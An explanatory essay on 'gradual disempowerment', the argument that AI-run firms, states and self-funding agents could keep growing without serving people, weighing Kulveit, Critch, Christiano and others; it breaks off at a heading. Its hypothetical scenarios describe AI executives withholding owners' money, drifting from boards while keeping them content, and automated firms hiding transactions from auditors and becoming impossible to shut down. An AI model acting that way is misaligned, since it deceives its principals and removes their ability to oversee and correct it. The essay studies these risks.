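# AI-powered growth centres: firms, states and autonomous agents that could expand without needing people

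## Why firms and states serve people today

A growth centre is an organisation or agent that expands by turning what it produces into more capacity to produce. A bakery chain that spends its profits on new ovens is a growth centre, and so is a state that builds a port with tax revenue and then taxes the trade. Until now, growth centres have needed people to do the work, buy the goods, pay the taxes and fight the wars. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could remove that need. Firms, states and self-funding AI programs would then keep expanding whether or not people benefited, and this could happen without anyone planning it.

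*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument at length. It starts from the claim that economies and governments serve human interests fairly well today, though nothing guarantees this. They do so because they can't run without people.

The firm is the most familiar kind of growth centre. It sells things, covers its costs, and either pays out what remains or reinvests it in growth. The share it reinvests is its reinvestment rate. A state expands by drawing money and people from a territory and using them for things that let it draw more, such as roads, schools and armies. The newest kind is the autonomous economic agent, an AI system that earns, holds and spends money without a person approving each decision. For example, a program might sell translations online, pay its computing bill from the takings, and rent more machines to run more copies of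 itself. Kulveit and colleagues write that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves", in which case they would have no staff to pay and no shareholders to satisfy.

### A cup of coffee

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show why an economy full of self-interested people looks helpful. When a nurse buys a cup, her money goes to the café, which pays the barista and the roaster. The roaster pays the importer and the shipping line, and some of the money reaches the farmer and the scientist who bred a hardier coffee plant. They all work mostly for the pay, and none of them has to care about the nurse.

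The nurse has money because a hospital pays her, and the hospital pays her because it can't treat patients without nurses. The barista, in turn, spends his wages at other businesses. Wages therefore become spending, which pays further wages, and the people at each end of this loop can walk away. The barista can quit if the café pays too little, and the nurse can buy her coffee elsewhere if it's bad.

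Implicit dependence is a firm's or state's need for human work, spending, taxes or obedience, which makes it serve people without anyone telling it to. Explicit control is deliberate steering by people, such as voting, regulating, owning shares, striking or boycotting. The same choice can fall under either, depending on the motive. A customer who switches cafés because the coffee tastes burnt adds to implicit dependence, while one who switches because of how the café treats its staff is exercising explicit control.

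Kulveit and colleagues think implicit dependence on people matters more than deliberate pressure. Most of what an economy produces follows from millions of ordinary purchases and working days, and comparatively little from campaigns or strikes. They add that people find this dependence hard to see because nobody has ever lived without it. That seems right, but it also means there is no economy without human workers and buyers to compare with, so any estimate of how much implicit dependence contributes is partly guesswork.

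The coffee story is also simplified, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Real supply chains have monopolies, pollution that nobody pays for, and buyers who know less than sellers. Markets have also supplied things most people now find repugnant, and human trafficking is still profitable because some people demand it. Implicit dependence gives people influence roughly in proportion to what they can spend or withhold, so a coffee farmer with only one possible buyer has little.

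### A public school

Even a ruler who cares only about power has a reason to fund schools. The state pays teachers out of taxes, and their pupils grow up to earn more and pay more tax than they would have without schooling. Some become officials, who can run a tax office because they can read and count, and others become soldiers. If a government neglected its schools, a couple of decades later it would have less revenue, less capable officials and a weaker army.

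Kulveit and colleagues take this from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive largely because they relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. A state competing economically needed an educated workforce, and one that drew its army from the general population needed those soldiers to be motivated, which gave it reasons to teach people and to extend their rights. (States that live on oil revenue, and so need their citizens' taxes less, are the usual test of the idea.)

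States depend on people's obedience as much as on their money. Most people pay their taxes and follow the law without supervision, and no government could afford enough police to make them do so. Officials use their own judgement when they apply rules. Soldiers and police can refuse orders or stand aside while someone else topples the government, and they are less likely to stay loyal to a government that is hurting their home towns. Dictators also depend on this cooperation, because they need people to staff the secret police. In a democracy, elections and public consultations also give people explicit control.

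Depending on people has not made states kind to them. States that needed soldiers conscripted them and sent them to die. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states fully dependent on human beings have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They claim only that dependence left people some influence even under bad governments, and that a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. They worry about losing this limit on how badly things can go.

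### Acting for someone else

Firms and states act through people who work on behalf of others. A principal is the person or group that an agent, such as a manager or an AI system, is supposed to act for. Shareholders are the principals of a chief executive, who is the principal of the managers below. Voters are the principals of a parliament. The usual problem is that agents have their own interests and know things their principals don't. A chief executive may buy up rivals because running a bigger company pays better, even if the purchases don't benefit shareholders. Principals try to control agents with audits, bonuses, dismissals and elections, but these take money or effort and none works perfectly.

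An AI system can also be an agent in this sense. It is aligned to the degree that it does what its principal wants. Suppose a coffee roaster puts an AI system in charge of purchasing and tells it to cut costs, and the system does so honestly and within the law. The system is aligned, but whether this benefits farmers or coffee drinkers depends on the roaster's goals and on what the roaster has to do to stay in business. Aligned AI alone therefore doesn't ensure that firms and states serve people, because the organisation giving the instructions may be drifting away from what people want.

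Voting can lead an organisation to do something that nobody in it wants. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to build a factory. They agree to build only if demand will hold up, the loan is affordable and the site is safe, and they vote on each question separately. Ana doubts only the demand, Ben only the loan, and Carla only the site. Each question passes two to one, so the company builds a factory that all three directors think is a mistake.

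Selection is the other way, and it matters more for growth. If a firm earns a return *r* on its capital each year and reinvests a share *s* of those earnings, its capital grows at the rate *r* × *s*. Suppose two coffee roasters start out the same size and both earn 10% a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of its earnings and grows at 9%, while the other reinvests three-tenths, pays the rest to its owners, and grows at 3%. After 25 years the first is about 8.6 times its original size and the second about 2.1 times, so the first holds roughly four-fifths of their combined capital. The coffee business would then seem to put expansion first, even if nobody in it had changed their mind, because firms that paid their owners more would make up less of the total.

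A result like this is structural. Incentives and selection produce it, so replacing the people or AI systems involved would not change it. The example assumes that both firms keep earning 10% however large they get, but real firms run out of customers. Much of the disagreement over AI is about whether a lack of customers would still limit growth if customers didn't have to be human.

### The claim in four steps

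The claim about AI puts these pieces together:

1. AI replaces people in some function, such as roasting, accounting, tax collection or guarding a border.
2. The organisation's need for people falls.
3. Explicit control weakens along with that need.
4. Competition favours the organisations that expand fastest, including those that have cut people out.

The end of the chain is decoupling, the loss of the link between a growth centre's success and what people want.

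None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. A firm can replace its whole staff with machines and still depend completely on people, because people buy what it sells. To stop needing people altogether, it would have to sell to machines, or to other firms in a closed loop of trade.

The link between dependence and explicit control is easiest to see with strikes and boycotts. A strike withholds work, and a boycott withholds money that people mostly earned by working, so both lose their force against a firm that needs neither. By contrast, people who lose their jobs can still vote and collect dividends on their shares. To argue that falling dependence weakens voting, Kulveit and colleagues must also assume that rich firms will use their money to shape policy and opinion, and that a government that no longer relies on its citizens loses less by ignoring them. Both assumptions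 are plausible but not obvious, and much of the dispute is about them.

The argument from competition is that a company that insists on human review of every decision will lose ground to one that doesn't, and that states face the same pressure from rival states. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a board that overrules its company's AI systems and sees the share price fall because the AI systems had the better strategy. The profile treats the risk as potentially very important but expresses great uncertainty about how likely any of these scenarios are.

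It's easy to confuse this claim with more familiar worries about AI. In the best-known one, an AI system acquires goals its makers never intended, hides them, and seizes power. Decoupling needs no such system. 80,000 Hours stresses that it could happen even if every effort to prevent scheming AI succeeded, with AI systems following human directions throughout. Misuse is different again, because it needs a villain: someone who turns AI on other people, say by building a biological weapon or launching a cyberattack. In the four steps everyone may be doing something sensible, like cutting costs or keeping up with a neighbouring country's army. (A small group could of course exploit the result, and some people think that is the likelier danger.)

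Decoupling also differs from unemployment. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to others. Even in a deep slump, firms still need buyers and states still need taxpayers, which is partly why governments try to end slumps. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a future in which people live well on dividends or state payments while their influence over the economy shrinks towards nothing. That future would look prosperous by the usual measures.

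### What AI systems can do unaided in late 2026

The most detailed figures on AI replacing people come from inside the companies that build it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. OpenAI cautions that some of the gain may reflect which tasks researchers choose to hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The same article reports that pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named behind GPT-6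 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. At Anthropic, a rival developer, the evaluation group METR found capability scores rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, working largely as an assistant to researchers who remain in control. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to the conclusions, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Agents work reliably only on much shorter tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that they succeed four times out of five only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, even after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards. AI as Normal Technology's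 *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written the papers, and who knew they were judging AI work, rejected both results. The logs showed that the agents had dropped good ideas early and then failed to change course. All of this evidence concerns research done at a computer, so it is a poor guide to when machines could replace baristas, dockers or soldiers.

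## The view that growth will stop depending on people

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagined how a firm might lose all its ties to people. His example is a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers want to feed their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, because each change raises profits. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. The batteries now go into trucks that haul raw materials between other automated firms. Mines, roads and factories multiply, and the statistics show growth, but nobody benefits.

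Firms have been replacing workers with machines for a long time, but replacing human customers is harder because someone else has to pay the firm. Alexander suggests a loop of two companies. One buys steel and makes mining robots, and the other buys mining robots and produces steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so the pair could go on expanding whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots. This is the simplest closed production loop, a set of producers that supply one another with everything they need and require no human labour or buyers. Alexander admits that a real economy is vastly more complicated, and that he doesn't know whether one could ever form a closed loop.

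He also gives a good reason to think it wouldn't. The first companies had to sell to people, the next ones sold to those companies, and so on, so every chain of customers should end in a person. Chains of investors should also end in people, which would leave humans as "the stockholders of last resort". Nobody would pay to set up a pointless loop of steel and robots.

That leaves accidents and drift. Alexander's example of an accident is a pair of pricing algorithms that pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. Drift could happen if each company served its customer slightly badly. As an illustration, suppose a hundred layers of companies stand between the nearest human buyer and a mine, and each layer passes on 99% of what the previous one wanted. Only about 37% of what the buyer wanted would reach the mine. Alexander's real-world example is a proposal to build floating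 platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit tiny delays between the two markets. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls zero-sum financial speculation "human-detached" activity, and argues that it has so far been restrained because companies and countries still need people.

Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it. His scenario is roughly what he would expect if AI reached human level without quickly becoming superintelligent and the economy grew fast.

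### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, explains how the loop could form without an accident. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or machine causing it.

In the first story, competing technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flow and staff and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, including settling quarrels between colleagues. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

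The most automated firms can now negotiate and close deals faster than anyone else. Automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities form a small trading economy with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. This "production web" needs less and less from outside. One member develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, machines have replaced all the human workers at most of the companies, and the workers have left with generous retirement packages.

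At this point people are better off, because the web sells them many goods very cheaply. But the firms find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Nobody can bring a convincing antitrust case either, because that would require showing harm to consumers, who are doing well. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, the web's facilities are too well defended and too essential to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. Resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, gradually run out.

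Critch then retells the story with the parts swapped. In one version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, some banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports of what the companies spend money on and why. Some countries relax these rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow them or become less important.

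A much faster version, which also ends with people dying out, starts with software that lets developers launch organisations that run themselves. These are in effect autonomous economic agents, and they broker deals for a cut of the profit. Dozens exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company. They give away houses, cars and yachts to discourage opposition. Early in the second year, three of the organisations start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

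The preference for fast trading partners is the important step. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which describes pressure on companies to automate internally and to deal with other fully automated companies because those deals close sooner. Together, these pressures could produce Alexander's loop as a by-product. A construction firm that picks its steel supplier for speed isn't trying to cut people out of the economy, but enough such choices might have that effect.

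### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

Critch calls competition of this sort a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the group keeps going if someone wanders off, and that person will usually catch up. It is agent-agnostic because whoever is in front leads, and the group arrives much the same if the leader drops back. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

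A control loop keeps such a process going by counteracting disturbances, as a thermostat does with changes in a room's temperature. In the production web, the disturbance might be a construction firm that brings back human managers. Its quotes now take a week instead of an hour, so its automated clients go elsewhere. It then has to drop the managers again or lose work to its rivals. Either way, the share of building work that automated firms do returns to its earlier path. The loop works equally well whether managers or engineers are replaced first, and whether banks automate or lose their customers to competitors that have.

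Fixing or shutting down one company or AI system would be like distracting one of the walkers, because the process could continue without it. So Critch also wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he says that finding that level will take more research. He doesn't think all such processes are bad. He endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply regulation, which would use a similar process to protect people.

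Critch's stories show what robustness would look like, but they can't show that the real economy has it, because he wrote them all to end the same way. He suggests that readers who find the stories easy to picture probably find the market forces behind them realistic. That's reasonable, but people can easily picture unrealistic things too. The stories also describe parts of the supply chain in very little detail. "Precision manufacturing" firms that can build almost anything do much of the work that Alexander wasn't sure anyone could do.

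### Six claims and four incentives

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from firms to states, and also to culture, meaning the ideas, habits and art that people pass on. Kulveit and colleagues build it from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human preferences fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. Two things keep them that way: explicit control, and their dependence on human work and thought.
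3. If they come to need people less, both of these weaken, and what they produce may drift from what people want.
4. Where they already reward harmful results, AI systems may chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Because they affect one another, trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will probably become disempowered, which means unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable even to keep themselves alive.

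The fourth claim doesn't depend on the third. A company that profits from an addictive product could use AI to make it more addictive while still employing many people and selling only to humans. So some of the harm could come well before any decoupling.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the first claim. The argument assumes that economies and governments serve people well enough to preserve the feedback that corrects mistakes. If they don't, remedies that rely on that feedback may fail. This is a bigger problem for the proposed solutions than for the warning.

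The sixth claim is the hardest to accept. A government can drift far from what its citizens want while they still own houses and can vote it out. For citizens to be disempowered, the drift has to outpace every correction, and Kulveit and colleagues argue for this mostly by describing how each correction might weaken.

They give four incentives for firms to adopt AI, all of which would work on ordinary managers. One is competitive pressure, which drives the production web. Another is scale. A law firm that needs fifty more junior lawyers has to wait years for universities to train them, but it can copy software for the cost of the computing. The copies also don't get tired, so investors have reason to prefer businesses that can grow this way.

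Kulveit and colleagues call the third incentive a governance gap. Employing someone brings minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax, and they argue that AI systems face few equivalent costs. They describe AI as being in a "regulatory vacuum", which seems too strong now that the European Union and China have binding rules, although rules about what a chatbot may say do not close the gap in payroll tax.

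The fourth, anticipatory disinvestment, can start before the AI works. If a student and a hospital both expect software to read medical scans by the time she qualifies, she has a reason to study something else and the hospital has a reason not to train her. A few years later the hospital is short of specialists and has to buy the software. Expecting the change has helped to bring it about, even if the forecast was too optimistic.

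### Richer but less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could turn out. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even get richer, while their share of the economy shrinks. The labour share, the part of national income paid for people's work, tends towards zero, and people live on dividends, redistribution or a basic income. More and more of the economy goes into things like computing infrastructure that serves other machines. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is enormous.

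Relative disempowerment could become absolute if people have to compete with automated firms for things in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold and people's incomes grow fivefold. They could buy five times as much of anything whose price hadn't changed. But automated firms also want land for factories and power stations, and if their bids raise its price twentyfold, people can afford only a quarter as much land as before. Food and housing, which need land, would also become more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need, even while entertainment and other things AI can produce cheaply stayed abundant.

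Wages may give little warning that growth is ceasing to depend on people. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, produces a similar curve for people who coordinate the work of others. Better AI leads to larger firms, which at first makes human coordinators more valuable, but further progress makes them less valuable.

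*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a conclusion close to relative disempowerment from a different starting point. In its "Hollow Economy", measured activity grows explosively but humans have very little control. Firms keep the gains from automation while everyone else bears the risk of a catastrophe. But the paper presents this as the outcome without shared ways of checking AI work and rigorous pricing of liability. It also describes how practice with AI simulations could give people the experience they once gained as apprentices, which would counter anticipatory disinvestment.

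Either outcome would be an existential catastrophe only if the disempowerment were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that permanent disempowerment means people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. That seems the right standard. A century of relative disempowerment that ended in successful reform wouldn't meet it, though that century might still be bad.

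### Would better people change the result?

People who hold this view call the outcome structural. One way to test that claim is to imagine replacing all the managers, shareholders, officials and AI systems involved with better-intentioned ones, and ask whether the outcome would change.

Alexander's example of a battery company suggests that people's motives might not make much difference. The inventor, workers, chief executive and shareholders have quite different motives, some nobler than others, but the company still makes batteries for profit. Kulveit and colleagues say that their scenario doesn't require AI systems to scheme, only people and institutions to follow "their local incentives". A kind manager who keeps her staff while her competitors automate may end up with a smaller company.

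Selection between firms depends on how much each one reinvests, as with the two coffee roasters. Suppose two firms start with equal assets and both earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything and grows at 20%. The other pays out a quarter of its earnings and grows at 15%. After 30 years the first is about 237 times its original size (1.2³⁰) and the second about 66 times (1.15³⁰), so the first holds about 78% of their combined assets. The share of their combined earnings that is paid out falls from 12.5% in the first year to about 5.5% after 30 years, although neither firm has changed its policy.

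If the second firm's owners instead pay out half of its earnings to staff and charities, it grows at only 10%, and after 30 years the other firm holds 93% of the assets. The two firms together then pay out about 3.4% of their earnings, which is less than when the second firm paid out a smaller share.

If both firms pay out a quarter, however, they always stay equal in size. So replacing *everyone* does change the result, provided that the replacements all show the same restraint and no newcomer enters. The structural claim therefore depends on newcomers. Suppose one with 1% of an industry's assets grows at 20% a year while the rest grow at 15%. It would take about 108 years to reach half of the total, which leaves plenty of time for a political response. If AI raised the two growth rates to 100% and 75%, it would take about 34 years.

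Like the coffee example, these calculations assume that returns don't fall as a firm grows. If the larger firm's return dropped to 15% while the smaller one still earned 20%, both would grow at 15% and their shares would stop changing. The example shows how expansion could crowd out payouts, but it doesn't show people losing control, because a firm that reinvests everything still has an owner who might later decide to spend the profits.

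People can also lose their jobs without any manager deciding to dismiss them. *Organizing Intelligence* distinguishes two cases. Firms that mix people and machines gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. But where an industry has already split into firms that use only people and firms that use only machines, a change in AI capabilities can wipe out the human firms all at once, even if their managers refuse to dismiss anyone.

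So good intentions are likely to fail when people act on them separately, but may succeed if something binds everyone, including newcomers. Critch allows for this possibility, since he thinks it would be valuable to give every participant a strong preference against pushing humans aside. He thinks this should be combined with changes to how participants compete.

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch estimates about a 35% chance of extinction through early loss of control of an AI system. He estimates a further 50% chance of extinction through "industrial dehumanization", the gradual automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people, and expects most of that risk to fall between 2030 and 2040. These are personal forecasts that the essay doesn't derive from a model.

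He now says the driver is successionism, his term for accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He expects 1–10% of people to tolerate this willingly and to gain power as it happens. If that's right, replacing those people with better-intentioned ones would change the outcome, so this version fails the test as stated. It passes a weaker one, since improving everyone else's intentions might achieve little if the economy kept rewarding the successionists. He proposes building up industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping humans alive and well.

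### Where is the resistance?

People in these scenarios offer little resistance. Jedlička (2026) makes this the centre of a critique of gradual scenarios in *Why do we need social singularity?* He examines the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a 2025 account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He argues that every feedback in both accounts makes the danger worse, whereas real societies also react in ways that slow the process.

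Jedlička starts with the fact that people act on what they expect. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction about AI could have the opposite effect, alarming people so much that they prevent what was predicted. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect AI. This could happen before the technology arrives.

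The other mechanisms he finds missing concern how such reactions develop. When people organise, their opponents organise too. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Early decisions can also be hard to undo, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge would prevail. Countries with different institutions may take different paths. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, but others will resist because they feel a freedom is threatened, a response psychologists call reactance.

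The older accounts already cover some of this. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss checks and balances, such as states regulating markets, but judge this restraining feedback inadequate because it may weaken or simply move the problem elsewhere. They also write about AI companions at some length, though not about reactance. Critch's story already includes lock-in, as facilities that nobody can shut down. Lock-in could equally work in people's favour if governments fixed good rules early.

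In Critch's version with automated banks, people resist by asking their governments to shut down the production web. The governments find that they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Those people closely resemble Jedlička's AI-loyalists. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped police and armies to predict unrest and stop it.

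Both replies work best late in the process, when machines already feed everyone or do the policing. They apply much less to the years before that, when soldiers are human and a shutdown would only be expensive. Jedlička is right that this period has not been described well enough, but his examples don't show that resistance would succeed then. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the Swing rioters, who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. He grants that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived, and that suppressing a revolt might entrench the existing order for decades.

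People who hold this view reply that competition will reduce the differences between countries. In Critch's account, strict countries loosen their rules or lose significance. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies will be the ones where people have least power. But a country that fell behind could still grow and keep its people in charge, unless a faster neighbour conquered it or outbid it for things it couldn't do without. In the two-firm example, the slower firm ended up with 22% of the assets and was still 66 times its original size. For disempowerment to be global, conquest or outbidding would have to happen nearly everywhere.

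The accounts offer least on anticipation, although Kulveit and colleagues plainly hope that people will foresee the outcome and act to prevent it. They end by saying that people can still intervene, and if their warning worked, their scenario would not happen. Their argument survives most of the critique if it is read as a description of where incentives lead when nobody acts. A forecast would also need an estimate of how strongly people will react, which they don't give. Jedlička doesn't give one either. He assigns no probabilities, and he allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted them.

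People would lose influence permanently only if every attempt to interrupt the process failed, including the early ones. But a revolt that succeeded in one country would stop the process only there, and firms elsewhere would still choose the fastest supplier.

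## The view that owners and voters will stay in charge

An automated firm that picks its suppliers for speed still belongs to somebody. Its shareholders may no longer work, but they can ask for the profits, and an AI system that runs the firm and is aligned with them will hand the profits over. They can then buy food, houses or yachts, so the firm is still producing for people. Voters can tax the profits and share them more widely. On this view, people will stay in control of an automated economy as long as their AI systems do what they ask.

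The view developed as an objection to the production web, Critch's story of automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need people. After Critch published it on 31 March 2021, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy argued in the comments that it left out a step.

### At which decision does the firm stop paying?

Christiano accepts much of the story. He expects an aligned firm to automate fully, trade with other automated firms and produce about as efficiently as it can, and he expects competition to push it to save and invest heavily. But none of this determines what eventually happens to the proceeds. A firm run for its shareholders builds factories because factories make the shareholders richer, so Christiano asks Critch to identify the decision at which the firm stops benefiting them.

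Suppose a retired teacher owns a steel company run by an AI chief executive. She tells the AI to grow the company as fast as possible, to pay her when she asks, and to warn her of any danger. For ten years she takes no money, and the company keeps up with every rival. Then she asks for a dividend. If the AI refuses, or has arranged things so that the company can't pay, that is the kind of failure alignment research tries to prevent.

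Critch's scenario ends with people running out of oxygen and other essentials while the machines keep running, which makes this view harder to answer. Christiano points out that aligned machines would work as hard to secure oxygen as electricity, because their owners need oxygen. He would also expect an aligned chief executive to explain to the board, long before that point, where things were heading.

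To Kosoy, the failures in the story look like ordinary misalignment between AI systems and their owners. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* supports this reading, since it describes the companies' true objectives as "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from early training. If she is right, the story describes many separate cases of an AI system failing its owner, and the remedy is better alignment.

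Kosoy allows that AI systems serving different people could harm one another by failing to cooperate, even if each served its own user well. But she thinks people could use aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. Each system would also have a reason to become more cooperative if it thought the others might do the same. She presents this as plausible and says it needs more research.

### The board that gives up its meetings

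Critch answers with a scenario in which an automated chief executive at first meets its board regularly. The directors use the meetings to correct its decisions, but the meetings slow the company down while its rivals close deals. So the directors tell the system to act without consulting them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

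The system has followed its instructions throughout. Critch thinks the failure was in the bargaining between boards, so he would rather see new researchers work on cooperation than on making alignment cheaper. He also thinks it's dangerous to call a system simply "aligned", because alignment comes in degrees and small shortfalls can build up. His example is 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times, which is practically zero. But shortfalls multiply like this only if each one makes the later ones worse, as in Alexander's chain of a hundred companies. They don't if the teacher can get her money back whenever she asks.

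Christiano is willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, but he thinks this executive falls far short. His central examples of misalignment include a system that keeps its board content from one decision to the next while drifting further from what the board really wants, and one that takes people's property and gives it back only if they check on it every day. He says the obvious improvement for the shareholders would be to receive the benefits, whether or not competition eased.

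Critch accepts the word "misaligned", though he would have said "imperfectly aligned". Another commenter suggests that the remaining disagreement depends on how much work a check-in takes. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, a system that skips check-ins is only slightly misaligned at first, and competition causes most of the harm. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the human effort that training the system took, the owners never had a well-aligned system. That seems right, and checking could well get harder as systems become more capable.

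Another commenter asks whether firms have the goal of benefiting their shareholders even today. Firms are supposed to maximise the value of their shares, which isn't the same thing. Suppose a woman owns shares in a chemical company and lives downstream from its plant. Dumping waste in the river adds $500 to the value of her shares and ruins her health. An executive aligned with the share price would dump the waste. The company would never stop paying her dividends, so Christiano would find no decision of the kind he asked for, but she would still be worse off. The fault lies in the instruction to maximise share value. An executive that served her as a person would refuse to dump the waste, though the company might then lose business to a dirtier competitor. This example supports Critch's case better than one in which a firm stops paying dividends for no clear reason.

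### How much does it cost to look after people?

If looking after people slows firms down, competition could eliminate firms that do it, even if every AI system is aligned. Christiano thinks the slowdown is too small for that, and he refers to an argument that the researcher Carl Shulman made in 2012.

Shulman imagines two civilisations spreading through space. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with worthwhile lives, and the Locusts only want to spread. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, even though the Locusts devote no resources to happiness, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at close to the maximum speed. If the two split the reachable universe evenly, the result could still be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had taken all of it.

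The size of the payout matters a great deal in the example of two firms that both earn 20% a year. If one firm pays out a quarter of its earnings, its rival holds about 78% of their combined assets after 30 years. If it pays out only 1%, it grows at 19.8% a year instead of 20%, and the rival holds about 51% after 30 years. The rival would need about 765 years to reach 78%. Because the payout grows with the firm, 1% of its annual earnings after 30 years is more than twice everything it earned in its first year.

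In a similar calculation, Christiano estimates that if the world on average saves 99% of its income and one person saves 95%, her share of the world's wealth will fall by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (The formula used for the coffee roasters gives a loss of only about 31%, which helps his case.) He adds that taxes usually redistribute far more than this from high savers to low savers. He expects any harm to people from competition to come mainly through war or insecure property rights, which treaties might prevent.

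Critch agrees that supporting people would take very few resources in the long run. But he thinks that early in a race, when several groups are gaining powerful AI at once, those that care only about power could pull ahead by ignoring human values.

The 1% example can't test this, because its payout starts small and grows with the firm, while people need something closer to a fixed sum to live on. In a later debate, one commenter put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of world output, and another replied that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are now would take nearly all of it. Both could be right. An economy a hundred times larger could provide today's standard of living for 1% of its output, but it would have to grow that large first.

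Suppose two firms each start with $100 million and earn 20% a year, but one must spend a fixed sum on people every year. If the sum is $10 million, half of its first year's earnings, that firm holds about a third of the combined assets after 30 years. Its share then stays about the same, because the sum is tiny relative to its earnings. If the sum is $19 million, it ends up with about 5%, and at $20 million it never grows at all. The cost reduces the firm's share early on and then has little further effect, as Christiano's side would expect. But the loss can be severe, as Critch fears, if the cost takes up nearly everything the firm earns at the start.

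Critch imagines two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficient business grows up inside the first and makes that culture faster. The second lets a similar group grow to keep up. The two groups cooperate so well with each other that they eventually overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano asks why they would beat people who care about human flourishing but invest just as hard. Critch replies that the easiest way for such people to gain influence is often to invest in those groups or copy them. He adds that groups with uniform values may find it easier to coordinate.

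Christiano's counterexample is a widget industry in the United States and another in China. An American firm that gave its know-how to Chinese firms for free would lose out to one that charged for it, so competition works against the cooperation that Critch describes. Critch answers that two monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained. That's true, but firms working for their shareholders could make the same deal. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point, since Critch doesn't identify a lasting advantage that aligned firms couldn't share.

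### Would governments step in?

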